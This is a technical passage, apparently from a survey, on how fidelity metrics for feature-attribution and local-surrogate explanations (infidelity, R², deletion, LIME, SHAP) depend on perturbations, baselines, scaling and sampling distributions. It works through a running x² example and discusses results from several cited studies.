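The inputs of 1 in this example hide the difference between slopes and contributions. A gradient is a slope, the change in output per unit of the feature. Occlusion and Shapley values are contributions, the whole effect of replacing the feature with its baseline. For x² at x = 10, the slope is 20, and multiplying it by the distance to a baseline of 0 gives a contribution of 200. If x falls by 0.1, the output falls by 1.99. The slope predicts a fall of 2, but treating the contribution as a slope predicts 20. To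 score contributions, the vector I should consist of ones and zeros that mark which features are absent. Yeh and colleagues call slopes local attributions and contributions global ones, and they score the two separately.

### Experiments on images

Yeh and colleagues compared explanations on MNIST and on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They averaged the infidelity over 50 images, with 1,000 perturbations per image. For slopes, they moved the image to a black baseline with added normal noise. For contributions, they blacked out a randomly placed square. The squares were up to 10 pixels wide in MNIST, up to 15 in CIFAR-10 and from 10 to 30 in ImageNet.

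| Explanation | MNIST, noisy baseline | MNIST, squares | CIFAR-10, squares | ImageNet, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | – | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Optimal for the perturbation | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

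Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The last row has the lowest infidelity throughout the table, but Yeh and colleagues computed those attributions from 20,000 perturbations of the same kind they used for scoring. When they switched to the perturbations for which Shapley values are optimal, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the explanations in the last row are better in general.

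The last row is more useful as a lower bound. Apart from sampling error, no list of attributions can score below 0.46 on the MNIST squares, because the network doesn't respond linearly to them. About 1.9 of the gradient's 2.38 is therefore avoidable error. A user who computes the optimum can tell whether a poor score comes from the explanation or from the model.

The results for smoothing are less circular, because smoothing averages an explanation over noisy copies of the input and doesn't use the perturbations that define the score. It lowered infidelity for nearly every method and dataset and never raised it, though the reductions on ImageNet were tiny. Yeh and colleagues illustrate the reason with a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that b has no influence.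 But increasing b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The smoothed gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5) and predicts this rise correctly.

Yeh and colleagues also retrained the MNIST network to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. The gradient's infidelity on squares fell from 2.42 to 0.36, and they conclude that such training makes gradient explanations more faithful. However, SHAP's infidelity also fell, from 1.20 to 0.14, and the optimum fell from 0.46 to 0.06. All the scores fell by a factor of about five to nine, which may be partly because the new network's outputs vary less. If the outputs changed by a third as much, every score would fall to a ninth, even if the explanations were no better.

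### The study with 16 users

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether infidelity agrees with how well people understand an explanation. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two classifiers on them. One classifier relied only on the image. The other was trained on pictures in which 60% of the images were random, and it relied only on the caption. The 16 participants saw a picture, the classifier's prediction and an explanation, then said which half the classifier had used. Each participant did this for both classifiers with each of four explanations.

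| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimal for the perturbation | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%, or 16 of the 32 answers per explanation. The three lower results are 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, which are indistinguishable from chance and from each other. The optimal explanation led to 28, which is clearly better. The order of the four results matches their infidelity, but the results only support a difference between the optimal explanation and the other three.

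The perturbation in this study removed either the left or the right half of the picture, the two parts that participants had to choose between. The optimal explanation therefore gave participants the effect of removing each half. Its infidelity of 0.00 was guaranteed, because with only two perturbations that share no pixels, one can choose attributions that predict both drops exactly for any model. The study is good evidence that an explanation helps people when its perturbation matches their question. It doesn't show that infidelity under another perturbation, such as random noise, would predict how well people understand a model.

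### Output scale and normalisation

Doubling both f's output and the attributions quadruples infidelity. Scores of 15.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet therefore don't show which explanations were more faithful. The scale also matters within a single model. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) followed a common practice of computing attributions for logits but scoring them against probabilities. For a classifier with a single logit, a small change in the logit changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, and this maximum occurs at a probability of 0.5. There, the exact gradient of the logit predicts changes four times the actual size. Its errors are three times the actual changes, so its infidelity would be nine times that of an all-zero explanation.

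A common remedy is to multiply the attributions by the factor that gives them the lowest infidelity:

β = E[IᵀΦ · (f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(IᵀΦ)²]

Yeh and colleagues did this in their experiments, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses it to make different explanation methods comparable. The scaling corrects the mismatch between logits and probabilities for small changes, and it doesn't penalize methods whose attributions have arbitrary units. But β can be negative, so an explanation with every sign reversed gets the same score as the original, even though it marks each helpful feature as harmful. In the running example, slopes of 2, 0.001 and −2 all have an infidelity of 3s⁴ after scaling. It is therefore important to check that β is positive and, if the attributions are meant to be in the output's units, that it is close to 1.

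Scaling the attributions doesn't remove the units of the score. For that, one can divide infidelity by the mean squared change in output, E[(f(x) − f(x − I))²], which is the infidelity of an explanation that consists only of zeros. The result is 0 for a perfect explanation and 1 for one that predicts no better than "nothing changes". For slope 2 in the running example it is

3s² / (4 + 3s²)

or 0.007 for noise of 0.1 and 0.43 for noise of 1. Like R², this ratio is hard to interpret in flat regions. At x = 0 the correct slope is 0, and the ratio is 1 however small the noise.

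CrucibleXAI, a small explanation library, offers a version of infidelity normalised by variance and includes grades such as "Excellent". Grades make little sense for the raw score, because even an explanation of all zeros has an infidelity of at most 0.01 if no perturbation changes the predicted probability by more than 0.1.

Differences in scale probably also affected a recent comparison of metrics. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuilt each model's predictions by adding up the effects an explanation gives for each feature, and calculated R² on held-out data. They compared this R² with infidelity for four explanation methods, four types of model and 13 tabular datasets. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.12 across all the results, but 0.43 when they compared explanations of the same model on the same data.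 The pooled results mix probabilities with regression outputs in many units, which would weaken the correlation even if the two scores agreed on every model.

A correlation of 0.43 is still modest, but the two scores measure different things, since one concerns small changes to an input and the other the whole dataset. Another of Selbæk and Hammer's tests gives stronger evidence of a problem with infidelity. They deliberately damaged explanations to see which metrics would detect it, and infidelity failed when they shuffled an explanation's values. One possible cause is that SHAP values are contributions, whereas the small normal noise they used as the perturbation tests slopes.

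### Sampling noise

In practice, infidelity is an average over a limited number of random perturbations. In the running example, the squared error has a mean of 3s⁴ and a standard deviation of 9.8s⁴, so an average over n perturbations has a typical relative error of about 3.3/√n. This is about 100% for 10 perturbations, 46% for 50 and 10% for 1,000.

Iselborn and colleagues measured this noise for a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They generated 640 perturbations per image and repeatedly calculated infidelity from random subsets of 20 to 640 of them. The infidelity ranges of the explanation methods overlapped strongly. This procedure understates the noise, because large subsets share most of their perturbations. The scores of many LIME configurations for this network were also very close, with most differing by less than 1%.

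A comparison between two explanations can be reliable even when their ranges overlap. The actual drops in output don't depend on the attributions, so one can run the model once on each perturbation and use the same results to score every explanation. The scores then share part of their random error, which cancels when we subtract one from another. The average difference between two explanations' scores, with its own standard error, is therefore more informative than two separate ranges.

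Iselborn and colleagues propose the directed prediction change, an alternative that needs less computation. It replaces features with a baseline one step at a time, in order of their attributions, and records how the output changes. If a feature's attribution and the change in its value have opposite signs, the measure reverses the sign of the recorded output change. It uses no random sampling. It needed 40 model evaluations per image instead of 640 and took about 10 minutes instead of 82 in their timing test.

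They present it as a measure of the same property as infidelity, but the two scores only partly agree. Excluding LIME, the rank correlation between them was between −0.42 and −0.71 for four models. We would expect a negative correlation, since low infidelity is good. For LIME's configurations alone, the correlation ranged from −0.83 to +0.70. The new score uses only the order and signs of the attributions, so it can't show whether they predict the right amount of change. It also depends on a baseline, unlike infidelity with random noise.

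The two scores also disagree about explanations that are almost all zeros, which LIME produces when its penalty on large coefficients is too strong. Infidelity ranked these last, below some explanations that Iselborn and colleagues consider wrong. They see this as a fault because users can easily recognise an empty explanation but not a plausible, wrong one. However, without the factor β, an explanation can score better than all zeros only if it predicts the changes better than assuming no change, so it must contain some correct information. Adding β removes this guarantee, because an explanation with the wrong signs can then also score better than all zeros.

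### The choice of baseline

A perturbation that removes features has to replace them with other values, called the baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) studied how much the choice of baseline matters. It tested a related score called deletion rather than infidelity itself. Deletion replaces the pixels with the highest attributions first and measures how quickly the output falls. Across more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, which could be black, the mean colour, random noise or a blend of the surrounding pixels.

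Even for a linear model, the method with the best deletion score provably depends on how the removed pixels are replaced. With a baseline of zero, the best methods include occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the input. If the replacement instead adds uniform noise to the pixels, the plain gradient and its smoothed version score best. Infidelity avoids this contradiction because it multiplies each slope by the size of the change. A linear model's coefficients predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is 0 for any baseline. For a curved function, the baseline does matter, as in the running example, where the best slope could be 0, 1 or 4.

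Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove the information in a region without making the picture unlike the network's training data. None of the existing baselines they tested did both well. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images, and networks often predicted a class confidently for a picture made only of baseline. A large drop in output may therefore be caused by the strange picture and not by the missing feature. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) likewise criticises perturbation-based metrics for not checking whether the altered inputs resemble the model's usual data. An explanation with low infidelity on unusual inputs accurately predicts the model's outputs for them, but those outputs may be irrelevant to real pictures.

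Picard and colleagues' solution is to generate a baseline image that produces no activation in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off, but it requires access to the model's internals and gives each model a different baseline. A more practical check for a black-box model is to compute the score with several baselines and report whether the ranking of the explanations changes.

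### Infidelity in current toolkits

The name "infidelity" covers quite different calculations, as the following settings show.

| Source | Perturbation | Perturbations per input |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Noisy black baseline, or black squares | 1,000 |
| Iselborn and colleagues | Normal noise of 0.2 on some of the features | 640 or 1,280 |
| Selbæk and Hammer | Normal noise of 0.2 standard deviations | 50 |
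| *FRInGe* | Normal noise of 0.02 | 50 |
| Captum | The user must supply it | 10 by default |
| Quantus | Black squares, 4 pixels wide by default | 10 by default |

*FRInGe* (2026) introduces a variant of integrated gradients for images. Its noise is a tenth as large as that of Iselborn and colleagues. For slope 2 in the running example, this difference alone would lower infidelity by a factor of 10,000, from 0.0048 to 0.00000048.

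Captum's *Metrics* documentation page describes the version of infidelity in Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch. It has no default perturbation, so users have to choose one, which at least makes the choice visible. An optional helper calculates I from the original and perturbed inputs, with a setting for whether the attributions are contributions or slopes. In the Captum source code, the default setting is contributions. If the helper is used with this default to score the gradient of x² at x = 10, it divides a fall of 0.1 in x by the input and returns 0.01 as I. Multiplying this by the slope of 20 gives a predicted drop of 0.2, when the correct prediction is 2.

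Quantus, a library of metrics for explanations, applies infidelity only to images. Captum and Quantus can both normalise the attributions, but neither does so by default. Captum multiplies them by β. Quantus divides them by their largest value before scoring, so they no longer predict changes in the units of f's output.

Among other toolkits, InterpretDL replaces patches with grey instead of black, BEExAI adds random noise, and attribench uses β but sets it to 0 when all the attributions are zero. Two infidelity scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model output, the same perturbations and the same scaling. Even then, a lower score doesn't show that an explanation is more faithful in every sense. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity can rank explanations in the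 opposite order to other measures of faithfulness.

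## How the score changes with the sampling distribution

We tested each surrogate of x² with the same noise we had used to fit it, so the R² scores of 0.995 for the narrow surrogate and 0.667 for the wide one come from different tests. If we swap the tests, both scores fall. The narrow surrogate has an R² of 0.503 with noise of standard deviation 1. The wide surrogate has an R² of −23.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, even though its slope of 2 is exactly right.

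To see why, write a for the standard deviation of the fitting noise and b for that of the evaluation noise. The surrogate is g(z) = 2z − 1 + a². At a point z = 1 + bu, where u is a standard normal variable, its gap from f is b²u² − a². Since u² has a mean of 1 and u⁴ has a mean of 3, the mean squared error is

E[(b²u² − a²)²] = 3b⁴ − 2a²b² + a⁴

The variance of f's outputs depends only on the evaluation noise and is 4b² + 2b⁴. Dividing the error by this variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives the scores above.

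We can also write the error as 2b⁴ + (b² − a²)². The first term comes from the curvature of f and is present for any straight line. The second is the square of a constant offset, because the best line for the evaluation noise, 2z − 1 + b², differs from g by the constant b² − a².

For the wide surrogate on narrow noise, the curvature term is 0.0002 and the offset term is 0.9801. The variance of f is only 0.0402, so the offset accounts for nearly all of the −23.4 score. Lowering the line by 0.99 while keeping the same slope would raise the score to 0.995. For the narrow surrogate on wide noise, the offset term is again 0.9801, but the curvature term is 2 and the variance is 6. Most of this error comes from curvature, which no line can remove.

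| Evaluation noise b | R² of the best line for that noise | R² of the narrow surrogate | R² of the wide surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.755 | −2,498 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | −23.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.838 | 0.389 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.503 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.002 | 0.146 |

The ranking of the two surrogates reverses at a noise of about 0.71. The narrow surrogate's score also gets worse when the evaluation noise falls below 0.1, because its offset of about 0.01 stays the same while the variation of f shrinks toward zero. Below a noise of about 0.005, its R² is negative too.

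Average error changes more predictably than R² between distributions, at least in one direction. The density of the narrow noise is at most 10 times that of the wide noise at every point, so for any f and g, the mean squared error on the narrow noise is at most 10 times that on the wide noise. R² has no such limit, because its denominator can shrink much faster. The error also has no limit in the opposite direction, because the wide noise produces points that the narrow noise almost never does. With d independent features the factor is 10ᵈ, so the bound is of little use for more than a few features.

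### The offset in real explanations

LIME's surrogates have this kind of offset on real data too. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compared LIME with sparse linear surrogates that must match f's output exactly at the explained input. LIME's surrogates systematically missed that output but sometimes had a lower average error than the constrained surrogates. Koriche and colleagues attribute this advantage to the mismatch.

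In the running example, a line that misses the curve at the input can have a lower average error than one that matches it there. The tangent at x = 1, 2x − 1, matches the curve at the input and has a mean squared error of 3b⁴. The least-squares line is less accurate at the input but more accurate around it, and its error is 2b⁴. The tangent's average error is therefore 50% higher.

The ranking was different under another measure, the relevance error. Koriche and colleagues compute it by averaging the squared change in f's output over only the perturbed copies for which the surrogate gives the same output as for the original. Their surrogates consistently beat LIME on this measure. If a surrogate is exact at the input, it outputs f(x) on all of these copies, so its relevance error is its ordinary squared error on a narrower distribution.

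This gives a bound similar to the factor of 10 above. Suppose the surrogate uses k features, and each feature of a copy keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where a larger σ keeps the copies closer to the original. A copy keeps all k values with probability (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k), and then the surrogate's output cannot change. The average error over these copies is therefore at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the average over all copies. With five features, this factor is 32 if each value changes half the time (σ = 0), but only about 1.3 if each value changes 5% of the time (σ = 3). So when the copies are heavily altered, a low average error is much weaker evidence of a low error on the copies that keep all k values.

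### Fidelity at growing radii

Laugel and colleagues showed how a fixed surrogate's fidelity varies with the size of the neighbourhood. They drew points uniformly from spheres of increasing radius around the input and computed the surrogate's AUC on the points from each sphere. They expressed each radius as a share of the largest distance from the input to any point in the dataset.

The first black-box model was a random forest trained on "half-moons", an artificial dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents. LIME, with its default settings, explained three predictions in different parts of the plane. The forest's class boundary ran in a different direction near each of the three inputs, but LIME's three boundaries all had slopes close to that of the overall division between the crescents. The AUC was markedly lower in small spheres than in large ones. LIME's surrogates were thus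 more faithful to the forest as a whole than to its behaviour near the three inputs.

Laugel and colleagues criticize LIME for sampling from the whole dataset, which the kernel weights don't sufficiently correct for. Their method, Local Surrogate, searches in growing spheres around the input until it finds a point of another class, then fits the surrogate to points drawn uniformly around that boundary point. They compared it with LIME and with a version of LIME whose kernel width they tuned for each dataset.

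| Dataset | LIME | LIME with tuned kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On half-moons, tuning the kernel raised the score nearly as much as sampling at the boundary did. On the four real datasets, tuning raised it by at most 0.03, and on the tennis data the tuned version scored below the default. These scores are averages, and individual inputs varied widely. On the credit data, the standard deviation was 0.21 for LIME and 0.12 for Local Surrogate.

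The radius for the half-moons row is unclear, because the table's caption gives 0.05 but the text gives 0.2. For the other four datasets, both give 0.05. The radius matters because the same experiment shows that LIME's AUC depends on it. A sphere of radius 0.05 will often contain only one class, which leaves AUC undefined, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius can be too small to reach the boundary. If the averages exclude inputs with undefined AUC, they mainly reflect inputs close to a boundary, where a method that samples at the boundary has the greatest advantage.

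A radius curve describes a single explanation only if the surrogate stays the same along the curve. Other experiments refit the surrogate at every width. Gaudel and colleagues plotted LIME's R² against the kernel width for two inputs from the Wine dataset. It never exceeded about 0.60 and didn't always rise with the width. Shrestha and colleagues measured the RMSE of refitted LIME surrogates for a random forest on the Diabetes data. It rose from 0.072 at a width of 0.1 to 0.141 at 0.3, fell to 0.105 at 1, then rose to 0.247 at the default width.

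In these experiments, both the surrogate and the test change with the width. In the table for x², a newly fitted line scores 1.000 at a noise of 0.01, while the wide surrogate scores −2,498. A user who already has an explanation needs the score of that existing surrogate, not of a newly fitted one. The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. Tan and colleagues found that GLIME's fidelity peaked at a smaller radius in a cube than in a ball.

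### Explanation methods as local approximations

So far the competing surrogates have differed only in how they sample points. Han and colleagues' local function approximation framework covers eight methods, including some that don't look like surrogates. Each method adds random noise to the input or multiplies the input by it, and the explanation is the surrogate g with the lowest average loss over the changed copies. The average loss may be zero only if g agrees with the model f throughout the neighbourhood.

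Each of the eight methods uses one of two losses. The first is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g. The second, gradient matching, is the squared difference between their gradients with respect to the noise. Gradient matching determines g only up to a constant, so it does not penalize the kind of offset that gave the wide surrogate its score of −23.4.

The last column of the table applies each method to x² at x = 1, with zero as the baseline.

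| Method | Perturbed copies of x | Loss | Result for x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Normal noise added | Squared error | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added | Gradient matching | 2 |
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Gradient matching | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | All features multiplied by one random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | 1 |
| Gradient × input | All features multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradient matching | 2 |
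| LIME | Random features set to zero, with an exponential kernel | Squared error | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error | 1 |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error | 1 |

C-LIME is a version of LIME with continuous noise, and the wide and narrow surrogates are examples of it. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With normal noise, C-LIME's least-squares fit and SmoothGrad's averaging give the same slope in expectation, although C-LIME uses only f's outputs and SmoothGrad needs its gradients.

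As before, 2 is right for small changes in x and 1 for setting x to zero. Han and colleagues use such differences to explain why popular methods so often disagree about a prediction: the methods approximate the same model in different places. Yeh and colleagues' results on which explanations score best on infidelity lead to the same conclusion.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Han and colleagues state their no-free-lunch theorem in terms of worst-case losses. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in the permitted family G can achieve over all inputs. If a surrogate g from G has a worst-case loss of at most ε in some neighbourhood of x, then x has another neighbourhood in which the worst-case loss of g is at least d.

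The proof uses a new neighbourhood made up of all points on the straight line from x to the input where the loss of g is largest. The worst-case loss of g in this neighbourhood equals its worst-case loss over all inputs. No surrogate in G can have a worst-case loss over all inputs smaller than d, by the definition of d. The proof does not use ε, so the theorem holds however good or bad the explanation is.

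We can apply the theorem to x² by limiting the inputs to between −10 and 10. The line with the smallest worst-case gap is then the constant 50, which is off by 50 at −10, 0 and 10, so d is 2,500 for squared loss. The narrow surrogate has its largest gap at −10, where f gives 100 and g gives −20.99. The squared loss there is about 14,600, which is above d, as the theorem requires. But the new neighbourhood extends 11 units from the input, or 110 times the standard deviation of the fitting noise, and few people would expect an explanation at x = 1 to hold that far away.

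The theorem is therefore weaker than its name suggests, because it doesn't show that neighbourhoods close to the input conflict. If f were exactly linear within 5 units of the input and curved beyond that, a single surrogate would be perfect in every neighbourhood within those 5 units. The theorem would still hold because of the curvature further away.

It also concerns the worst case, while most fidelity scores are averages. A surrogate that is off by 1 on a thousandth of the neighbourhood and exact elsewhere has a worst-case squared loss of 1 but a mean squared error of 0.001. Finally, a large loss in the new neighbourhood doesn't imply that a different surrogate would do better there. For example, with noise of standard deviation 2, the best line for x² has an R² of only 0.333.

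Calculating the best line for each neighbourhood is better evidence of a conflict between them. For x², the noise changes the intercept of the best line but not its slope, so two users with different neighbourhoods in mind could share one slope. For x³ at x = 1, the slope is 3 + 3s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The slope is therefore 3.03 when s is 0.1 and 6 when s is 1, and no single value suits both users. Refitting the surrogate at a few noise levels will show how much nearby neighbourhoods conflict, which depends on how f bends near the input.

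#### Tests with two kinds of noise

To illustrate the theorem, Han and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as its health spending. For 100 test inputs, they used each method to find the least important features, then changed those features and recorded how much the prediction moved. If a method is good, changing the features it finds should hardly affect the prediction.

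When features were replaced with zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input. When normal noise was added instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best. The pattern was the same for a dataset of home-equity loan applications, for other models, and for changes to the most important features instead of the least important.

These tests clearly show that the choice of perturbation can determine which method scores better, as Han and colleagues also conclude. But the tests don't confirm the theorem, because the same pattern can occur when g matches f perfectly. Take the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. The gradient ranks x₂ as less important because its coefficient is smaller. Occlusion ranks x₁ as less important because setting it to zero changes the output by only 0.3, compared with 0.9 for x₂. Suppose the test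 perturbs the feature each method ranks as less important, and a smaller change in output is better. If the test sets that feature to zero, occlusion scores better, with a change of 0.3 against 0.9 for the gradient. If the test moves the feature by 0.1, the gradient scores better, with a change of 0.1 against 0.3 for occlusion.

When f is linear, d is zero and nothing follows from the theorem. The experiments included a linear regression, so at least part of the pattern comes from the difference between slopes and contributions. The rest may come from differences in how well the methods approximate a curved function, but the tests don't separate the two causes. The tests also use only the ranking of the features, so a surrogate could do well in them even if its outputs were badly wrong.

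### Comparisons in which the test changes with the method

Some recent papers compare explanation methods by scores that come from different distributions. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that, like Local Surrogate, concentrates on the class boundary. The method draws points near the input and runs an adversarial attack from each one, which is a search for the smallest change that makes the classifier switch class. It then runs a second attack back to the original class. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. The explanation is a logistic regression fitted to many such pairs.

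Fidelity here is the R² between the surrogate's probabilities and the classifier's. ABLE was evaluated on a held-out subset of the points drawn near the input, and each of the other methods on points drawn with its own sampling procedure. Over 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, ABLE's most faithful variant averaged 0.906, while LIME and GLIME both averaged 0.502. The largest gap was on Covertype, a dataset on forest vegetation, where ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026 for one network.

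ABLE had to match the classifier over a far smaller neighbourhood than LIME did. ABLE adds normal noise to standardised features and shortens any noise vector longer than 0.2 to that length. With six or more features, practically every vector is longer, so nearly all the points lie 0.2 from the instance being explained. On the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, each feature typically moves by about 0.04 standard deviations. By default, LIME samples across the whole spread of the training data.

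In the running example, this procedure would give the narrow surrogate 0.995 and the wide one 0.667. These scores would not show that the wide one is better on wide noise. The published averages can't show whether ABLE's advantage is real. It may be, because on a common set of points at a distance of 0.2, LIME might score even lower than 0.502, just as the wide surrogate dropped to −23.4.

Khadka and colleagues tried radii from 0.2 to 1 and chose 0.2 because it gave the highest fidelity. With 150 neighbourhood points, the average R² was 0.908 at 0.2 and 0.890 at 1. The difference is small, but the radius also determines the evaluation points, so choosing it by the score means choosing the easiest test. Three of ABLE's four variants also use the classifier's gradients, which LIME doesn't need. The variant that uses only inputs and outputs averaged 0.831.

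Shrestha and colleagues avoided the main problem by scoring every method on the same points. *SymTorch* (2026) also describes a comparison on shared points, in which LIME and a nonlinear variant, SLIME, are fitted around the same inputs and compared with a neural network on held-out points from the same neighbourhood. For classifiers, however, the reported score is the difference between the surrogate's and the network's predicted probabilities at the explained input alone, so a surrogate could score perfectly and be wrong everywhere else.

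#### Different ways of dividing an image

For images, how the picture is divided into regions also changes the test. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They compared regions that follow the page layout with regions from SLIC and Quickshift, two standard algorithms for finding patches of similar colour. In each perturbed copy, they blacked out a random set of regions, half of them on average.

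Besides R², they measured deletion and insertion. Insertion, the reverse of deletion, restores the regions of a blacked-out page in order of importance, which should quickly raise the network's confidence.

| Regions | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Quickshift | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
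| Text boxes only | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one region | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions aligned with the layout give more faithful explanations. They also point out that changing the regions changes the explanation problem, which makes the R² column hard to interpret. With text boxes only, every copy of the page keeps its original background and loses some of its text, whereas with SLIC a copy loses irregular patches of both. Each of the five scores therefore measures how well a surrogate predicts the network's output on a different set of damaged pages.

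Even with the same network and page, the division into regions can change the score substantially. Suppose a network recognises invoices by a printed code and needs the whole code to do so. If one region contains the code, a linear surrogate can reach an R² of 1. If the division cuts the code into three regions, the network responds only when all three are visible, and the formula for interactions, k/(2ᵏ − 1), limits a linear surrogate to an R² of 0.43 with equally weighted copies.

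Insertion and deletion scores also depend on the regions, but a high R² isn't enough to judge an explanation by. Treating the rest of the page as one extra region gave the highest R² in the study and the worst deletion score. The best evidence for text boxes comes from a check that doesn't use R². Earlier research had found that networks trained on this dataset often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. The text-box explanations ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. On those 15 pages, the SLIC explanations ranked the code among the top five regions only 5 times, and the code's average rank on the other 10 was about 39.

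### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison uses the same new points, weights and output scale for every surrogate. Each point must therefore be converted into the inputs each surrogate takes. For LIME on tables, that means converting the point's feature values to bins. For image surrogates that use different regions, one could black out small random squares and give each surrogate the share of each of its regions that remains visible.

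Shared points can still favour one method, as Amparore and colleagues warned about LIME in their own comparison with SHAP. Scoring every surrogate on every method's points can address this, as in the table for x², which uses two kinds of noise. If one method scores best on every set of points, the choice of points doesn't affect the conclusion. If each method scores best on its own points, as the narrow and wide surrogates do, no method is best overall, and the report should state the neighbourhood in which each one is better.

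It also helps to fit a new surrogate directly to the evaluation distribution Q, using separate points. If g_Q is the best linear surrogate there, then for any linear surrogate g on the same features

E over Q of [(f − g)²] = E over Q of [(f − g_Q)²] + E over Q of [(g_Q − g)²]

The first term on the right is the error that no linear surrogate can avoid on Q. The second is the extra error g makes because it was fitted elsewhere or fitted poorly. For x² they are 2b⁴ and (b² − a²)². Separating the two terms would help explain a result such as LIME's 0.026 on Covertype. If a new linear surrogate also scored close to zero on the same points, the network would not be linear at that scale, and better sampling wouldn't help. If it scored 0.9, the problem would be LIME's fit.

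The second term also shows whether a poor score affects the coefficients. If g_Q − g is nearly constant over the evaluation points, the two surrogates have the same slopes and differ only by an offset, as with the −23.4. If it varies, the coefficients differ, so a user who reads only those would get a different explanation.

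## Choosing the sampling distribution for a given use

Even when every surrogate is tested on the same points, someone has to choose those points. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, criticize researchers for proposing methods before defining the problem. In their example, a model refuses a customer credit. The customer may want to know how they differ from similar people whose applications succeeded, while a regulator may want to know whether the model discriminates. One explanation is unlikely to answer both questions.

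Poyiadzi and colleagues compared the neighbourhoods used by six surrogate methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, Local Surrogate, LORE, PALEX and LEAP. PALEX replaces randomly chosen features with values from the training data, and LEAP adds noise only along the directions in which the data vary near the input. All six aim to explain a single prediction, but the researchers found that such methods are usually presented without a clear statement of the need they serve.

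The table shows what seems to follow for three common uses.

| Use | Changes to the input that matter | Evaluation distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a prediction | Altering a suspected feature while the others stay fixed | Independent changes, with more than one way of removing a feature |
| Telling an applicant what to change | Changes the applicant could actually make | Draws from those changes, reaching past the class boundary |
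| Stating the reasons for a refusal | Swapping the applicant's values for those of someone just approved | Factors replaced by a reference near the passing score |

### How far the surrogate has to reach

The use also determines how large the region must be. *Understanding surrogate explanations*, by the same group, calls this size coverage and measures it as the radius of a ball around the input. A surrogate that covers a smaller region can be simpler or more faithful, but an explanation that holds only in a tiny ball is of little use. Any report of a fidelity score should therefore include the coverage.

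Coverage can also change what the explanation implies. In one experiment, the black-box model was a neural network trained on half-moons. For each radius, researchers fitted 500 logistic regressions, each to 200 random points. Accuracy generally fell as the radius grew, and the average coefficient of one feature went from negative to positive, so someone reading that coefficient would draw opposite conclusions at different radii.

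One can also fix the lowest acceptable fidelity and search for the largest region that meets it, instead of fixing the radius and measuring fidelity. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) does this for boxes centred on the input. The paper scores each point as 1 − |f − g| and requires at least 0.75, so f and g may differ by at most 0.25 anywhere in the box. For x² at x = 1, we can find the largest such interval exactly.

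| Surrogate | Gap at the input | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent, 2x − 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Narrow, 2x − 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
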